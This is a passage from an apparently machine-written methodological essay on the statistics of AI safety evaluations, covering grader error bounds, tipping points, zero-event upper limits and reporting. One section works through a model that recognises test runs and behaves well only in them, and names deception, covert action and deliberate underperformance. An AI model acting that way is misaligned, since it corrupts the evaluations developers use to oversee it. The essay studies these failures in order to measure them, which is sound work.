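In the customer-support example, the observed pass rate fell by 0.25 points although the true rate had risen by 2. Suppose the developer knows that the grader's J is 0.85 without the intervention, and can defend only a limit of 3 points on how far its sensitivity and specificity each change with it. The bias derived earlier was

a × p₁ − b × (1 − p₁),

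where a is the change in sensitivity, b is the change in specificity and p₁ is the true rate with the intervention. The weights p₁ and 1 − p₁ add up to 1. The bias is therefore largest when a is +3 points and b is −3 points, which makes it +3 points whatever the true rate is. Reversing both signs gives −3. Subtracting each extreme from the observed effect and dividing by J gives

- lowest true effect = (−0.25 − 3) / 0.85 = −3.8 points
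- highest true effect = (−0.25 + 3) / 0.85 = +3.2 points.

Schultzberg proves that every value in between is also possible, provided the grader's accuracy isn't already within 3 points of 0% or 100%. The table shows how the set changes with the assumption when the true rate without the intervention is 63%.

| Assumed change in the grader's accuracy | True effect, in points |
|---|---|
| No limit | −63 to +37 |
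| Sensitivity and specificity each change by up to 3 points | −3.8 to +3.2 |
| Only sensitivity changes, by up to 3 points | −2.4 to +2.0 |
| Only sensitivity changes, and it falls by up to 3 points | −0.3 to +2.0 |
| No change | −0.3 |

The single number in the last row is the only entry that excludes the true gain of 2 points.

The same 3-point limit weakens the coding result less. The observed fall of 4.25 points implies a true fall between 1.25/0.85 and 7.25/0.85, or 1.5 to 8.5 points. This range doesn't account for sampling error, so the developer has to widen it. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses a method by Guido Imbens and Charles Manski that moves each end outwards by a multiple of its standard error, about 1.64 when the range is wide. With 2,000 runs in each arm and J estimated from 200 labels, the widened range runs from a rise of 0.5 points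 to a fall of 10.6. With 10,000 runs in each arm, the smallest plausible fall would be 0.6 points, but adding more runs could not raise it above 1.5.

To set the limit, Schultzberg suggests labelling outputs from both arms and using the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. With 200 labelled replies per arm in the customer-support example, the standard error of the difference in sensitivity was about 4 points. Even if the two sensitivity estimates matched exactly, the interval would include differences of up to about 8 points, and using 8 points as the limit would widen the set to between −9.7 and +9.1.

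### How large the error would have to be

A developer who can't defend a particular limit can use a tipping-point analysis, which finds how large an error would make the effect disappear. The developer then judges whether an error of that size is plausible. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) explains that this suits researchers who struggle to name the likely size of an error but can recognise an implausible one. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) reports that regulators increasingly request such analyses in reviews of clinical trials.

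In the coding example, the grader flagged 13.5% of sessions without the intervention and 9.25% with it. In the table, the grader's sensitivity is fixed at 0.90 in both arms, and its specificity is fixed at 0.95 without the intervention. Only its specificity with the intervention varies.

| Specificity with the intervention | True rate with it | Fall from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 2.7% | 7.3 points |
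| 0.95 | 5.0% | 5.0 points |
| 0.97 | 7.2% | 2.8 points |
| 0.98 | 8.2% | 1.8 points |
| 0.99 | 9.3% | 0.7 points |
| 0.997 | 10.0% | None |

Specificity would have to rise from 95% to 99.7% to erase the effect, so the intervention would have to prevent about 94% of the grader's mistaken flags. As with OpenAI's deception monitor, such a change is plausible mainly if most of the mistakes come from one habit that the training also removed.

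The result stops being statistically significant much sooner. With 2,000 runs in each arm, the 95% interval includes zero once specificity reaches about 97.5%, which requires only halving the mistaken flags. *Assessing contribution of treatment phases through tipping point analyses via counterfactual elicitation* (2021) also distinguishes the point where significance disappears from the point where the effect does. A developer should report both, because only the first depends on the number of runs.

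The analysis also shows which labels to collect. About half the flags in the intervention arm are correct if specificity is still 95%, compared with about 97% if the intervention had no effect and specificity is 99.7%. Someone could tell these cases apart by reading 50 flagged sessions from that arm.

Medical trials face the same problem when a treatment changes how easily doctors detect a disease. *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments Subject to Outcome Misclassification* (Heng and Shaw, 2022) defines a trial's "warning accuracy" as the measurement accuracy above which researchers can be sure that errors haven't changed the conclusion. In one trial it discusses, of the drug finasteride, doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in fewer men on the drug than on a placebo (18.4% and 24.4%), but high-grade cancer in more of them (6.4% and 5.1%). Later studies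 suggested that misdiagnosis might explain this. Assuming no false positives, the true rates of high-grade cancer would be about equal if doctors detected, for example, 90% of cases on the drug and 71% on the placebo.

A common worry with usage logs is that conversations differ in ways the logs don't record. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimates how refusals affect whether users continue by comparing near-identical prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. It calculates how much a hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of refusal to overturn each result, and treats a result as strong if it survives a factor of three.

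### Claims that need no estimate of the effect

One confirmed case in the sandbox shows that the system can produce the behaviour under the test's conditions. A person has to confirm the case because the grader may have flagged it by mistake. If the case is in the intervention arm, it also shows that the intervention hasn't eliminated the behaviour, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter it.

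If the sandbox provokes a behaviour at least as much as real use does, a developer can treat the true sandbox rate as an upper limit on the deployment rate. For example, if the true sandbox rate is 10% without the intervention and 5% with it, the deployment rates are at most 10% and 5%. These limits don't establish that the intervention helps, because it could still raise the deployment rate from 1% to 4%.

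The upper limit can fail if a model hides the behaviour under test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real sessions. The test scenarios make misbehaviour ten times as likely, so it misbehaves in 20% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, but it always behaves well in the runs it does recognise. If it recognises 95% of runs, the sandbox rate is 1%, half the deployment rate. In this example, the limit holds only if the model recognises at most 90% of runs.

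Vishwarupe and colleagues consider deception, covert action and deliberate underperformance the behaviours most exposed to this failure. They would limit a safety claim to the test conditions when separate evidence indicates that tests suppress the behaviour enough to reverse the claim. If tests are known to suppress a behaviour, its sandbox rate is still a lower bound on its rate in comparable deployment situations.

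### What zero events can establish

If a behaviour has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that zero cases in 520 runs gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate, and zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 runs with no cases. If the grader catches only 90% of cases, the developer should divide the limit by 0.90, which raises 0.57% to 0.64%.

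The limit applies to the population of tasks the developer sampled. It does not bound the failure rate in deployment without an assumption linking that population to deployment, because all the deployment failures could come from a kind of request that the sandbox almost never includes. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another on a measure of textual similarity, but only about 0.06 with the real queries. Kaur notes that the benchmark prompts could still resemble real attacks, for which no large public collection exists.

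The runs must also be independent. If the 520 prompts are ten variants of each of 52 templates, and all variants of a template give the same result, there are only 52 trials and the limit is 5.6%. If results within a template correlate at only 0.1, the limit is about 0.8% under the beta-binomial model, one of the methods Kaur recommends for clustered prompts. Likewise, a hundred attacks by an expert who adapts each one to the previous response count as one trial.

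A reported rate of 0% may not mean zero cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't identify an exact count. Two cases in 520 runs also round to 0%, but they support a higher upper limit (1.2%) than zero cases would.

A low upper bound on the failure rate per session can still allow a high risk of failure over a long project. If the rate is 0.57% per session, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent sessions is 44%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that a record without failures can bound the risk of a whole campaign only when combined with a model of the consequences of failures.

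Finding no cases is also weak evidence that an intervention has made a rare behaviour rarer. Zero cases in 520 runs is 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it gives a developer almost no evidence that an intervention halved a behaviour this rare.

### How to report the result

Before seeing any results, the developer should write down the behaviour, the population of tasks, the main correction and the limits on the grader's errors. Chen and colleagues add that the limits should come from data separate from the main results. Otherwise a developer could pick the specificity that gives the most flattering result. As shown earlier, the choice of specificity moved the relative reduction from 40% to 65%.

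The report should begin with the raw effect, including the number of cases and runs in each arm. Each corrected value then needs its assumption, the source of its error rates and an interval that includes the uncertainty in those rates. For the coding agent, with 270 flags in 2,000 runs without the intervention and 185 in 2,000 with it, the report might contain:

| Assumption about the grader | Source of error rates | Fall in the sandbox rate | 95% interval |
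|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw effect) | None | 4.25 points | 2.3 to 6.2 |
| Equal accuracy in both arms | 200 human labels | 5.0 points | 2.7 to 7.3 |
| Accuracy differs by up to 3 points | The same labels, and a limit set from earlier interventions | 1.5 to 8.5 points | −0.5 to 10.6 |

Below the table, the developer would give the two tipping points and say what, if anything, links the sandbox to deployment. If nothing does, the report should give no deployment figure. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also record the model version, the sampling settings, any excluded cases and, where a safety threshold applies, the value chosen in advance.

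To calculate an interval for a harm rate, readers need to know what was counted as well as how many. Kaur describes Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could calculate an interval for the share of prompts, 0.33% to 3.09%, but not for the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact count and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate.

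### Whether wide bounds can guide a decision

Statisticians have long complained that bounds like these are too wide to use. As Manski recounts, William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a worst-case analysis of missing survey data in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting values too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes a similar objection to worst-case bounds on causal effects, which often include zero. A range of −3.8 to +3.2 points may seem useless to a developer who has to ship or reject an intervention this week.

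Manski replies that a narrow estimate based on an indefensible assumption only hides the uncertainty. He also criticises researchers who switch to a different quantity because they can estimate it precisely. A developer who reports a precise sandbox effect as if it were the deployment effect makes much the same mistake.

A developer can also combine bounds with a decision rule. Manski favours minimax regret, which chooses the option whose worst possible loss, compared with the best choice in hindsight, is smallest. Suppose the coding intervention slows the agent down, which the developer considers as bad as 4 extra points of false reports, and the bounds put the true fall in false reports between 1.5 and 8.5 points. Shipping is at most 2.5 points worse than rejecting, if the fall is 1.5, and rejecting is at most 4.5 points worse than shipping, if the fall is 8.5, so the developer ships.

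The ordinary correction gives the same answer, since a fall of 5 points is worth more than a cost of 4. The two methods agree whenever the corrected value is in the middle of the set and the developer weighs gains and losses equally. In the customer-support example, both methods wrongly reject the change. From the single corrected value of −0.3, the developer might conclude that little is at stake, but the set includes the possibility that rejecting the change forfeits up to 3.2 points. The developer can compare that possible loss with the cost of labelling replies from both arms. In *Manski Acceptance speech Frontiers Award 18th edition* (2026), Manski lists failure to recognise the value of further research among the harms of false certainty.

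The case for reporting bounds is therefore strong when more evidence can be gathered or a mistake would be serious. A developer making a change that is easy to make and reverse may reasonably act on the corrected value alone. Bounds can also mislead, because they depend on an assumed limit on error. In the coding example, any limit below 4.25 points keeps the whole identified set above zero. A developer who chooses 3 points for that reason has no better grounds for concluding that the effect is positive than one who assumes that the grader is equally accurate in both arms.
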